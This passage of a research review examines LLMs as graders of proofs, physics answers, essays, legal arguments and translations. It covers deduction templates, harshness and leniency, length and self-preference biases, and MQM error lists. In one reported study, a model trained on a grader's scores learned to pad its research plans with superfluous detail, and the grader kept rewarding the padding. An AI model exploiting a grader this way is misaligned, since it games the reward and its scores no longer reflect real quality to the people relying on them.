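Ospanov and colleagues also built MABGrader, a grader that doesn't add up items. The model first writes a defence of every possible score from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair these defences are over several rounds, and an algorithm gives more rounds to the scores that look most promising. With Gemini 3 Pro, MABGrader reached a QWK of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt. The average signed error fell from 1.33 to 0.34. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, QWK stayed at 0.66.

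Part of the improvement may come from making the model argue for a 0, which requires it to consider whether an error has invalidated the whole proof. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect. A user of the template could easily borrow the idea by asking the model, before it subtracts any points, whether one fault makes the rest of the answer worthless.

### What happens to the work after the error

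A physics example shows that the treatment of later work can matter a lot. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), models marked solutions handwritten by the researchers, some perfect and some with typical student mistakes. The models marked the perfect solutions almost exactly as a person did. On the imperfect ones they made larger errors and were slightly too generous.

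One student had to calculate an electric field and then an acceleration, but used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip, gave credit for the work that followed from it, and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker decided that the wrong distance invalidated both the field and the acceleration, and awarded 1.

The human marker was not obviously right. The field between parallel plates is the voltage divided by the distance, so the slip makes the field about 6% too small. The acceleration is then too small by the same percentage, and the method is unchanged. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria.

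The disagreement comes down to whether the later work keeps its value once the grader grants the first error. Let $w$ be the deduction for the error itself and $v_j$ the points available for each later step $j$ that depends on it. Set $a_j$ to 1 if the step keeps its value and to 0 if it doesn't. The total cost of the error is then:

$$w + \sum_j (1 - a_j)\,v_j$$

Suppose that, on a 5-point problem, a student loses 1 point for a wrong distance, and the later steps are worth 3. The student gets 4 if the grader still gives credit for the later steps, and 1 otherwise. Either way, the grader penalises the error only once, but the score depends on how much of the work the grader counts as spoiled by it.

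To choose $a_j$, the grader should first check whether the later step would be correct if the earlier result were right. If not, the step contains a new error, which deserves its own deduction. If so, the grader still has to check whether the step shows what its points are meant to reward.

A student who divides by the wrong distance still shows that they know the formula. In the proof with the mislabelled point, the later reasoning is also valid once the grader corrects the label. But a step that relies on a false mathematical claim may prove nothing about the original problem, even if it follows from the claim. An error can also make the later work too easy, for example by turning a difficult equation into a trivial one. The student then hasn't shown the skill that the later points reward.

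Sometimes there is no later work to assess. In another of the physics solutions, the student left out a required transformation between two frames of reference and wrote nothing in its place. Every model gave the solution 7 out of 13, and the points for each part were the same across models.

These instructions could replace step 5 of the template:

> For each weakness, name the correction that would fix it. Merge weaknesses that need the same correction, and deduct points for them only once. If a later step depends on an earlier error, judge that step as if the earlier result were right. If the step is still wrong, list a new fault. If it is correct and still demonstrates what its points reward, deduct nothing for it. If it is correct but no longer demonstrates that, add the step's points to the deduction for the earlier error.

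This wording is an example and needs testing like any other prompt. It also leaves room for judgement, because examiners disagree about when a step after an error still shows the skill it is marked for. In the trigonometry answer from RealMath-Eval, analysing the wrong function probably took much the same skill as analysing the right one, yet the expert gave the later work far less credit than Gemini did.

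The prompt therefore has to include the examiner's convention, ideally with a scored example in which an early error affects later steps. For the physics problem, an example with a similar slip would have shown Gemini whether this examiner takes off 1 point or 4.

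## Harshness, leniency and other biases

A grader that finds the right faults and penalises each one once can still be biased. It may score everything too low or too high, or favour answers that are long, polished or written by the same model. Each bias produces a different pattern in the signed error.

| Bias | Pattern in the signed error | What a deduction list could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
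| Harshness or leniency | The average is below or above zero | Lower scores by sending the grader looking for faults, or raise them by starting from full marks |
| Favour for length or polish | The error rises with length or fluency | Give padding no credit, though a longer text also offers more faults to list |
| Self-preference | The error is higher for the grader's own writing | Require quoted evidence, though a model may not notice the mistakes it tends to make itself |

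Identifying these biases requires human scores because people also prefer some of these qualities. A grader that gives long essays higher scores is biased towards length only if it rewards length more than people do.

### Asking for faults

Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, had ChatGPT rate lecturers' own model answers to exam questions, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The prompt asked it to explain its choice and what was missing. When they dropped the request about what was missing, its rating of one answer rose from "very bad" to "good", with mostly the same reasoning.

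ChatGPT gave its verdict before its reasons, so any effect came from the instruction to look for gaps, not from writing the reasons out. But this was a single reply from an erratic model. It still rated one answer "good" with either a wrong sum or an irrelevant sentence about a cat added, but "very bad" with both.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this effect deliberately to correct a lenient grader in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The grader, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, checked research plans against lists of requirements. Telling it to list weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its judgments closer to those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model, though the paper gives no figures for this. The human experts in the study were also generally lenient, counting requirements as met when a plan had addressed them imperfectly.

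Tone alone can also lower scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton added three lines to a grading prompt to ask for a "harsh but fair" evaluator. GPT-OSS-120B rated explanations by four models on nine criteria, each from 1 to 5. Average scores fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points and spread out more, although nearly every relevance score stayed at 5. Overton had no human ratings, so the wider spread could reflect real differences in quality or just noise.

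### Strict and lenient roles

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured harshness against human scores in *Beyond Consensus*. Six small and mid-sized models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The strict prompt told the grader to assume the text had flaws unless it found clear evidence of quality. The lenient prompt told it to give at least a 3 unless there was an obvious failure. In another condition, a strict and a lenient grader read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds, and the researchers averaged their final scores.

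| Grader | Essays, signed error | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, signed error | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader, no assigned role | −0.14 | 0.504 | −0.35 | 0.458 |
| Strict | −0.75 | 0.499 | −0.61 | 0.447 |
| Lenient | +0.09 | 0.478 | −0.06 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient, after discussion | −0.59 | 0.424 | −0.45 | 0.409 |

The strict role made scores much lower but hardly changed their order, and the small drops in rank correlation could be due to chance. The effect also depended on the model. On the essays, root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, rose from 0.52 to 1.20 for GPT-4o-mini but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Gemma-3-27B.

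Song and colleagues measure the effects of both roles from the human average and describe the lenient role's effect as about a tenth of the strict role's. Compared with the single grader instead, the lenient role raised essay scores by 0.23 and the strict role lowered them by 0.61, but the effects on summary scores were similar in size, with a rise of 0.29 and a fall of 0.26. The single grader's prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator", which may have left less room for the strict role to lower those scores.

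Discussion between the strict and lenient roles didn't balance them. Averaging their separate scores would have given results about 0.33 below the human average on both tasks, but after discussion the scores were 0.59 and 0.45 below it. The template has one grader list both strengths and weaknesses, so the result may not apply to it, but it is a reason to doubt that listing strengths will offset the effect of looking for faults.

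The template is also more lenient than the strict role in one respect. It deducts points only for faults the grader can quote, so an unremarkable answer with no clear faults would get full marks. Under the strict role, which gives credit only for strengths the grader can demonstrate, the same answer would get a 3 or less out of 5.

A mathematics exam shows a similar split between score level and rank order. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 28 students' exams. A strict prompt required complete justification, and a liberal one gave credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation. The liberal prompt reduced the mean absolute error per question for all six models, from 2.22–2.52 points to 1.87–2.11.

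Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the researchers added the liberal prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh on this exam. The liberal prompt also didn't reliably improve the ranking of the exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean absolute error on exam totals fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 exams, the drop in correlation could be due to chance.

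### Three attempts at a legal rubric

A rubric can raise or lower scores as much as a role can. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) developed three successive rubrics for legal arguments based on real Chinese judgments. GPT-5.5 scored each argument from 0 to 4 on use of legal authorities, compliance with the task's constraints and validity of reasoning. The averages below use a 100-point scale and cover 200 answers that a lawyer also scored. The shares of high scores come from larger sets of answers, which differed between rubrics.

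| Rubric | Scores of 3 or 4 | Grader's average | Lawyer's average | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 79.8% | 76.8 | 75.5 | +1.3 |
| Strict | 40.0% | 56.3 | 75.5 | −19.2 |
| Calibrated | 70.2% | 71.3 | 75.5 | −4.2 |

The checklist gave fluent answers high scores even when they missed important constraints, so strong models' scores bunched near the top. Its average score was still the closest to the lawyer's, so the signed error alone would not have shown the bunching.

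The strict rubric sometimes treated ordinary omissions almost like failures to answer. The calibrated rubric kept severe limits for unreadable answers and answers that argued the wrong side, but gave partial credit for usable analysis. For example, a constraints score of 0 now caps the reasoning score at 2 instead of forcing it to 0, which also reduces double penalisation.

Across 280 answers, the calibrated scores still correlated only weakly (0.312) with the average of two lawyers' scores. Han and colleagues don't report this correlation for the earlier rubrics, so it's unclear whether calibration improved anything besides the level and spread of scores.

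### What a constant shift can repair

The simplest correction for a harsh grader is to add the same number of points to every score. If $b$ is the average signed error, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2 = b^2 + \text{Var}(g - h)$$

Subtracting $b$ from every score removes the first part but doesn't change the second (the variance of the signed errors) or the order of the answers.

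*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that adding a constant to a harsh grader's scores can greatly increase its agreement with human raters. One test used 258 essays by English learners, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as vocabulary and grammar. Jev, a classifier that chooses a score without writing reasons, matched the human score only 13.4% of the time, and its scores averaged 1.25 levels lower. Adding one level to every score raised exact agreement to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% that the human raters reached with each other.

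About half of Jev's scores must therefore have been exactly one level too low, and 13% were right. Given the average of −1.25, the other 36% must have been about two levels too low on average. After the shift, those 36% were still wrong, and the 13% that had been right were one level too high.

These figures overstate how well the correction works, because the researchers chose the shift using the same essays they tested it on. They also rounded half-levels up when averaging two raters, which accounts for about 0.23 of the 1.25 levels. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a fairer method, choosing the shift for each score from the other scores on the same criterion.

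Three LLM graders that did write explanations were also harsh on these essays, with average signed errors of −1.28 for GPT-5.6 Luna, −1.16 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and −0.77 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their harshness varied by trait. Luna scored cohesion 0.52 levels too low and grammar 1.95 levels too low. Adding 1.28 to all its scores would make cohesion 0.76 too high and leave grammar 0.67 too low.

Adding a separate constant to each trait's scores would correct those averages, but it couldn't distinguish between essays that the grader had scored the same. Luna gave 192 of the 258 essays the lowest grammar score, which the human raters gave once in 516 ratings.

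The shift needed to correct the scores also depends on the task. Jev and the three LLMs gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded scales, but not on the seventh, a set of chat replies. Combining the graders doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to err in the same direction. Taking the median of their verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate single grader.

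A deduction list can produce harshness that needs a different correction. If a grader finds the same faults as human graders but deducts twice as many points for each, its average signed error on the three imaginary answers below is −3.

| Points people deduct | Human score | Grader's score | After adding 3 | After halving the deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
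| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Adding 3 points to each score overrates the best answer, even with scores capped at 10, and underrates the worst. Halving the deductions gives the right score for every answer. Before choosing a correction, it is worth checking whether the signed error gets worse as more faults are listed.

### When people don't count mistakes

Luna was harshest on grammar, which is also one of the easiest traits to judge by counting mistakes. An older study suggests that people don't score essays that way. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared human scores with those of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Software counted the mistakes in the school essays, which included 1,783 opinion pieces about computers and 1,569 stories about patience.

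The table shows how each scorer's scores correlated with the number of mistakes and with length in words and punctuation marks. The second human rater's figures are similar to the first's.

| Scorer | Opinion, spelling | Opinion, grammar | Opinion, length | Story, spelling | Story, grammar | Story, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.20 | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
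| Llama | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.45 |

ChatGPT gave lower scores to essays with more mistakes, while human graders gave them slightly higher scores. The human scores were probably higher because longer essays contain more mistakes and human graders gave longer essays much higher scores. Kundu and Barbosa didn't compare essays of equal length, so the human graders may still have taken off points for mistakes.

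The correlations for ChatGPT are also too weak to explain how harsh it was. It gave the opinion essays an average of 1.90 out of 6, compared with 4.26 from the human rater, but the number of mistakes accounts for only a few percent of the variation in its scores.

The study still points to a problem for any method that adds up faults. If a grader takes off half a point per misspelling, a 500-word essay with ten misspellings loses 5 points and a 200-word essay with five loses 2.5, although the longer essay has fewer misspellings per word. A safer rule is to list misspellings as a single fault and base the deduction on how much they interfere with reading.

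ChatGPT's scores for the stories were roughly in line with such a rule. They averaged 2.32 when its explanation didn't mention spelling mistakes and 2.44 when it mentioned them without emphasis, but 1.39 when it called them "several", "numerous" or similar. Stories with many misspellings may have had other weaknesses, so spelling may not fully explain the lower scores.

Closer agreement with human raters isn't always the goal. The rubrics for these essays cover spelling and grammar, and Kundu and Barbosa suggest that the raters often overlooked parts of the rubrics. A grader that counts mistakes could agree with the raters less because it follows the rubric more closely than they did.

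### Length, polish and a model's own writing

None of these studies compares graders with and without a list of faults to see whether the list reduces length bias or self-preference, though a few of their results are relevant.

Goel and colleagues used their grader's scores to train a model that writes research plans. In early experiments the plans became much longer, which the researchers attribute partly to LLM graders' bias toward length, so they limited plans to 750 words. Even with that limit and a grader that listed weaknesses first, plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail. The grader's scores kept rising after Claude-4-Sonnet's had stopped keeping pace, and the researchers suspect that the grader was mistakenly rewarding the extra detail. Listing weaknesses may reduce a grader's bias toward padding somewhat, but it evidently doesn't eliminate it.

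A grader can also undervalue length. ChatGPT's essay scores had little or no correlation with length, while the human scores correlated strongly with it. A deduction list could make this worse, because it gives no points for the extra ideas in a longer essay but takes points off for the extra mistakes.

*LEGALSCOPE* reports results that suggest self-preference. The GPT-5.5 grader wasn't told which model had written each answer, but it gave GPT-5.4 Mini an average of 91.7, while two lawyers gave it 76.7. It gave Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave it 82.5. The grader may have favored the style of its own model family, but it also overrated one of the Qwen models by 9.2 points. It may instead have given more weight than the lawyers did to following the task's instructions, which the GPT models did well.

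Overton's test suggests the opposite. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-OSS gave its own explanations an average of 4.55 and the other models' explanations averages between 4.52 and 4.55. With the harsh prompt, its own average fell to 4.30, the lowest of the four. More than half of that drop came from the coherence criterion, where its own score fell from 4.86 to 3.63. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether the harsh prompt exposed real flaws in GPT-OSS's explanations or made it grade them unfairly.

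## Tests on translation: listing errors against scoring directly

Machine translation offers the closest published test of point deduction. Professional annotators in that field work much like the template's grader. They mark each error in a translation and label its severity, and the MQM formula turns these labels into a score. In the rival method, direct scoring, someone reads the translation and gives it a number. Researchers have prompted LLMs to use both methods.

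Most of the data comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a yearly contest between translation systems. People judge the output in segments of one or a few sentences. A grader can be tested on ranking whole systems by their average scores or on judging single segments. A teacher marking one pupil's essay needs a grader that passes the second test.

### Two prompts from 2023

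In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) used a prompt called GEMBA-DA to have GPT-4 score each segment from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar") without asking it to list errors. With their next prompt, in *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), they showed the model three worked examples and had it list the errors in a new translation, each with a category and a severity. They then used the MQM weights to turn the list into a score.

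They tested both prompts on the 2022 contest, with 54 sets of translations and about 106,000 segments. The table shows pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs of systems that the grader ranked in the same order as people did. The graders saw no reference translation.

| Model | Direct score (GEMBA-DA) | Error list (GEMBA-MQM) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9 | 86.5 |

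The published percentages are consistent with 274 pairs of systems, so listing errors ranked about five more pairs correctly than direct scoring did with GPT-4, and one fewer with GPT-3.5. Listing errors also had an advantage, because the human scores came from the same kind of error list and formula. On this evidence, the two methods rank systems about equally well.

The choice of error categories made a bigger difference. An earlier version of the prompt included "locale convention" errors, such as a wrong date or currency format, and reached 89.8% accuracy with GPT-3.5. Removing that category lowered accuracy to 86.5%. Kocmi and Federmann removed it anyway, because on Microsoft's own test data GPT-3.5 assigned 32% of all errors to that category, including the word "euros" in a correct translation from Czech.

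### Whole systems and single segments

GPT-4's direct scores ranked systems better than MetricX XXL, the best metric in the 2022 contest, which had an accuracy of 85.0%. MetricX did better on single segments, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of translations the grader and the human raters put in the same order. GPT-4 without a reference reached 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the languages, and MetricX reached 0.36 to 0.43.

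GEMBA-MQM had a similar weakness. On the 2023 contest it ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly, more than any other metric. But on a combined measure that gives half its weight to single segments, it scored 0.802, behind XCOMET-Ensemble, a metric trained on human judgements, which scored 0.825. The paper doesn't compare GEMBA-MQM with GEMBA-DA on single segments, so we can't tell from these results which prompt scores segments better.

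One reason for the difference between the two levels is that direct scores are often tied. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave 60.6% of the segments a score of exactly 95. Two of its scores picked at random are equal about 41% of the time.

Ties do much less harm to averages. Suppose system A gets 95 on 70% of its segments and 80 on the rest, while system B gets 95 on 60% and 80 on the rest. Their averages are 90.5 and 89, so A ranks first. But if the scores are independent, A and B tie on 54% of segments, and B scores higher on 18%.

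Averaging also cancels much of the random error, as in the WildBench rankings of chatbots. A typical error of 10 points per segment shrinks to about 0.2 points when averaged over 2,000 segments.

Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that the grader makes every time. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that about 60% of the translations from English to Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these a zero, as the instructions required. Four LLMs with the same instruction gave them high scores, and scoring more segments would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

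### When people list the errors and then choose a score

A third method lists errors but does not use a formula to calculate the score from them. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people mark each error as minor or major and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. The English-to-German translations came from 12 systems and one human translator.

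Each annotator produced both a list and a score, so the researchers could also use the formula to calculate a second score from the same list. They compared both scores with the contest's original MQM scores, which came from a separate group of annotators. The table shows Kendall's tau on single segments.

| Annotators | Errors marked per segment | Formula score | Annotator's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
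| 8 bilingual speakers | 0.45 | 0.170 | 0.227 |
| 10 translators | 1.00 | 0.236 | 0.250 |

In both groups, the annotators' own scores correlated better with the original scores than the formula's scores did, even though the original scores came from the formula. The gap was larger in the group that marked fewer errors. This makes sense because the formula gives full marks to every segment with no marked errors, while an annotator can still score those segments differently. But all four correlations are low, and two groups are too few to establish the pattern.

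A check on the annotators' attention supports this explanation. The researchers damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones. Annotators using Error Span Annotation marked the damage 56% of the time but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. Annotators using full MQM marked it 76% of the time, and the formula gave the damaged version a lower score 78% of the time. An overall score can apparently reflect an error that the annotator didn't mark.

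Kocmi and colleagues say that Error Span Annotation also produced better agreement than MQM, both between annotators and when the same people repeated the work two months later, but their figures are less clear. Kendall's tau between different groups was 0.254 for Error Span Annotation and 0.116 for MQM, but the two MQM groups used different software, and one marked over six times as many errors as the other. For repeated work, the Pearson correlation was higher for Error Span Annotation (0.403 to 0.189), while Kendall's tau was higher for MQM (0.207 to 0.149).

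The new method more clearly saved money, with labour for each segment costing roughly a third as much. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment instead of 49, and the MQM experts earned twice as much per hour.

One of the paper's examples shows how the formula can penalise a single error twice. The English sentence is "I've entered the burrata dimension", and the German translation uses a verb for entering data, *eingegeben*. The correct verb needs a different auxiliary, *bin* instead of *habe*, so the annotator marked both words. If both marks are major, the formula deducts 10 points for one wrong verb. The annotator could see that the two marks belonged together, and gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

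The weights seem reasonable. The researchers found that the weights that best matched the annotators' own scores counted a major error as 4.8 times a minor one, close to the usual 5. Dividing the number of major errors by segment length weakened its correlation with the annotators' scores from −0.52 to −0.37.

### The same method as a prompt

GEMBA-ESA is the prompt version of Error Span Annotation. The model first lists the errors. A second prompt then gives it the list and asks for a score from 0 to 100, with short descriptions of what 0, 33, 66 and 100 mean.

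The advantage people got from choosing their own score hasn't clearly carried over to models. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, with scores computed by a formula and with scores it chose itself. On their main measure, the average of accuracy on systems and on segments, QwQ got 68.3 with the formula and 68.1 when it chose the score. Choosing the score also took considerably more computation.

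A different model, Qwen2.5-32B, then chose scores from the reasoning models' lists. The results were close to what Qwen2.5 achieved alone, so it's unclear whether the lists contributed anything. A model that chooses its own score after listing faults may just be scoring on general impression.

A list of errors can also influence the score too much. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave annotators a list of errors from GPT-4, which they could correct before scoring. The final lists averaged 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 when people worked without help, and the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Different people annotated with and without the list, but the researchers suspect that it drew attention to the translation's flaws. An LLM grader may likewise score more harshly after reading its own long list.

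### Reasoning models that find too many errors

Zhan and colleagues' main experiment used the GEMBA-MQM method with four reasoning models on the 2024 contest. The models often listed errors in translations where people had found none. The paper calls this overestimation, but the models overestimated the number of errors and therefore scored the translations too low.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem, since the reasoning models did worse than ordinary versions of the same models in nearly half of the comparisons. Rewording the prompt in three ways left QwQ's result between 68.1 and 68.3. Changing the deductions to 3, 2 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors also had little effect, because the measures depend mostly on the order of the scores. The size of the deductions would matter more to a teacher who needs the right scores as well as the right order.

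The remedy was further training. The researchers took human annotations from the 2023 contest and turned them into 11,960 examples of short reasoning, each listing the errors that people had marked and then adding up the deductions. Three models trained on these examples improved on both kinds of test:

| Model | Systems, before | Systems, after | Segments, before | Segments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
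| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 85.1 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.3 | 85.8 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.7 | 83.8 | 51.5 | 55.9 |

The models gained 3.9, 5.9 and 8.7 points on the combined measure. They also wrote about one thirty-fifth as much reasoning, and QwQ's time for 1,000 translations fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. The formula stayed the same, so the improvement came from changes in what the models counted as an error. After training, they gave full marks more often to translations that people considered free of errors. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned minor errors.

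Before training, the two small models had exactly the same segment accuracy as each other in every language pair, probably because the measure treated all their scores as ties. If so, their scores for single segments were almost useless, even though the averages of those scores ranked systems far better than chance.

### How accurate the lists are

A grader can rank translations well even when its list of errors is poor, so the list should be tested separately. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. They used two of the linguists' lists as the standard and compared the third linguist's list and those of various LLM graders against it.

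Recall is the share of the errors in the standard that the grader also lists. Precision is the share of the errors the grader lists that are also in the standard. Two errors count as the same if the marked passages overlap by at least one character. Ranking accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs in which the grader prefers the same translation as the standard. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Recall | Recall, major errors | Precision | Ranking accuracy |
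|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8 | 65.3 | 44.3 | 75.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-5.2 | 19.9 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 60.7 |
| Detailed prompt, GPT-5.2 | 30.9 | 52.9 | 53.8 | 56.7 |
| Short prompt with two worked examples, GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| Same short prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 67.8 | 51.2 | 74.7 |
| Same short prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8 | 60.7 | 17.4 | 53.0 |

GEMBA-MQM found only a fifth of the errors, but the third linguist found fewer than half. The linguist's precision was also hardly higher than GPT-5.2's 42.1%, so the other 58% of the errors GPT-5.2 listed were not necessarily invented. Professionals disagree a lot about which imperfections to mark as errors.

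A fuller list of errors didn't always produce a better ranking. The detailed prompt found about 50% more errors than GEMBA-MQM, with better precision, but ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly. That drop may be due to chance, because with 300 pairs each ranking figure is uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way. Gemini beat GPT-5.4 at ranking by a wider margin than that, although GPT-5.4 found more errors. DeepSeek's result shows that false alarms can hurt ranking. It listed more than twice as many errors as the linguist, and its ranking was barely better than chance.

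Worked examples helped if they were good. Popov and colleagues chose two that covered most kinds of error and had annotations that several experts agreed on. Adding them to the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.2's recall to 39.8% and its ranking accuracy to 64.0%. Examples from the contest's ordinary annotations made the error lists slightly worse than using no examples.

Asking GPT-5.4 to reread its list and add missing errors raised recall from 51.5% to 58.4%, but precision fell from 46.2% to 40.5% and ranking accuracy didn't improve. Merging the lists of three different models worked better, with a recall of 60.3%, a precision of 45.8% and a ranking accuracy of 69.3%.

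Almaghout and colleagues also found that models do worst on minor errors. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On translations from the 2023 contest, F1 for minor errors was 0.33 between human annotators and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and humans. The scores for major errors were closer, at 0.45 between human annotators and 0.31 to 0.43 between models and humans.

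In their study, the models had to give the position of each error as character numbers. At least 80% of these pointed to the wrong words, so the researchers had to search for the quoted text instead. This is another reason to have the grader quote each fault.

### How an incomplete list can still rank translations

A grader that misses most errors can still rank translations if it misses them at about the same rate everywhere. Let $n_{\text{major}}$ and $n_{\text{minor}}$ be the numbers of errors in a translation, and $r_{\text{major}}$ and $r_{\text{minor}}$ the shares that the grader finds. Ignoring false alarms, the average deduction is:

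$$5\,r_{\text{major}}\,n_{\text{major}} + r_{\text{minor}}\,n_{\text{minor}}$$

GEMBA-MQM found about 40% of the major errors in the Russian translations, and Popov and colleagues' counts imply that it found about 15% of the minor ones. Most of the errors it missed therefore carried small penalties.

Suppose translation A has one major and four minor errors, and translation B has three major and four minor. A grader that listed every error would deduct 9 points from A and 19 from B. With the incomplete lists, it would deduct 2.6 and 6.6 on average, which is much too lenient but still ranks A above B.

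Luck matters more for a single pair. If the grader has a 40% chance of finding each major error, it finds more of them in B 61% of the time, the same number in both 30% of the time, and more in A 9% of the time. These chance differences cancel out over hundreds of segments, but that doesn't help a pupil whose only major error the grader happens to find.

The argument fails when the grader finds a larger share of the errors in some texts than in others, which can happen when the texts differ in length. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave three models the same translations either in segments or as whole documents. The models listed far fewer errors in a document than in its segments combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of errors for a typical whole document and about 1,000 when it received the document in segments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also got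 worse at ranking translation systems as the texts got longer.

### What carries over to essays and chat answers

A source text determines most of what its translation should say, so the grader can find omissions by comparing the two. When grading an essay, it has no comparable way to find missing arguments unless the prompt includes a rubric or a reference answer. Steps 1 and 2 of the template can only partly make up for this, because an essay doesn't have to follow a reference answer as closely as a translation has to follow its source.

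Translation annotators also share a list of error types that the field has developed over years. Even so, the Russian linguists found fewer than half of the errors the others had marked. Essay graders usually have only a rubric written for the task, so their lists of faults will probably agree even less. Adding more types of fault to the rubric can lead a model to find more errors but also to raise more false alarms, as Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found with subtypes of translation error in *Rubric-as-Experts*.

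Good translations also differ mainly in their faults. The Russian ones averaged 9.30 out of 10, so little else distinguished them. Essays differ in the strength of their arguments as well as in their faults, and a formula that only subtracts points can't measure that strength.

The weakness with long texts probably extends beyond translation, since it seems to come from how much models write. A grader that lists a smaller share of the faults in a long essay will favour it over a short one. Domhan and Zhu largely fixed the problem by showing the model the whole document but asking for the errors in one sentence at a time. Adding a direct score helped only in combination with this method. For an essay, the natural equivalent would be to ask for the errors in one paragraph at a time and then check separately for missing content, because a grader that looks only at the existing sentences will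 miss omissions.

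## Tests on essays, exams and open-ended answers: structured against plain prompts

The translation results don't show whether a model grades essays and other open-ended answers better with the six steps than with a plain rubric. To test this directly, researchers could have one model grade the same answers twice, using the same rubric and examples. Only the second prompt would ask it to list strengths and weaknesses, assign penalties and subtract them from the maximum score. The researchers would then compare both sets of scores with human scores.

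No published experiment appears to have compared point-deduction prompts with plain prompts for grading essays, exams or open-ended answers. The evidence concerns parts of the method, and most of it comes from five recent studies. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain rubric with four more elaborate methods. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes to rubrics. In *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a model collected evidence from each answer before scoring it. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tried 27 prompts on each of three models, using university essays. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) rewrote unclear criteria and measured whether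 LLM graders then agreed more with people.

| Study | What varied | Models | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | Plain rubric or one of four elaborate methods | Five, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Essays, biology answers, records of AI agents at work, chatbot replies | The plain rubric usually had the lowest error |
| Huynh and colleagues | Separate calls, examples and context | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B | School essays, chatbot answers | The helpful change differed by model |
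| Wang and colleagues | Direct score, or evidence first | GPT-4o, two Llama models | School essays, short answers | QWK rose in 9 of 12 tests |
| Corsi and colleagues | Criteria, calibration and scoring method | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | University essays | No prompt was best everywhere |
| Han and Kim | Wording of disputed criteria | Five, including Claude Opus 5.5 | Summaries, medical answers, dialogue | On summaries, graders agreed more with each other but not with people |

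### One plain rubric against four elaborate methods

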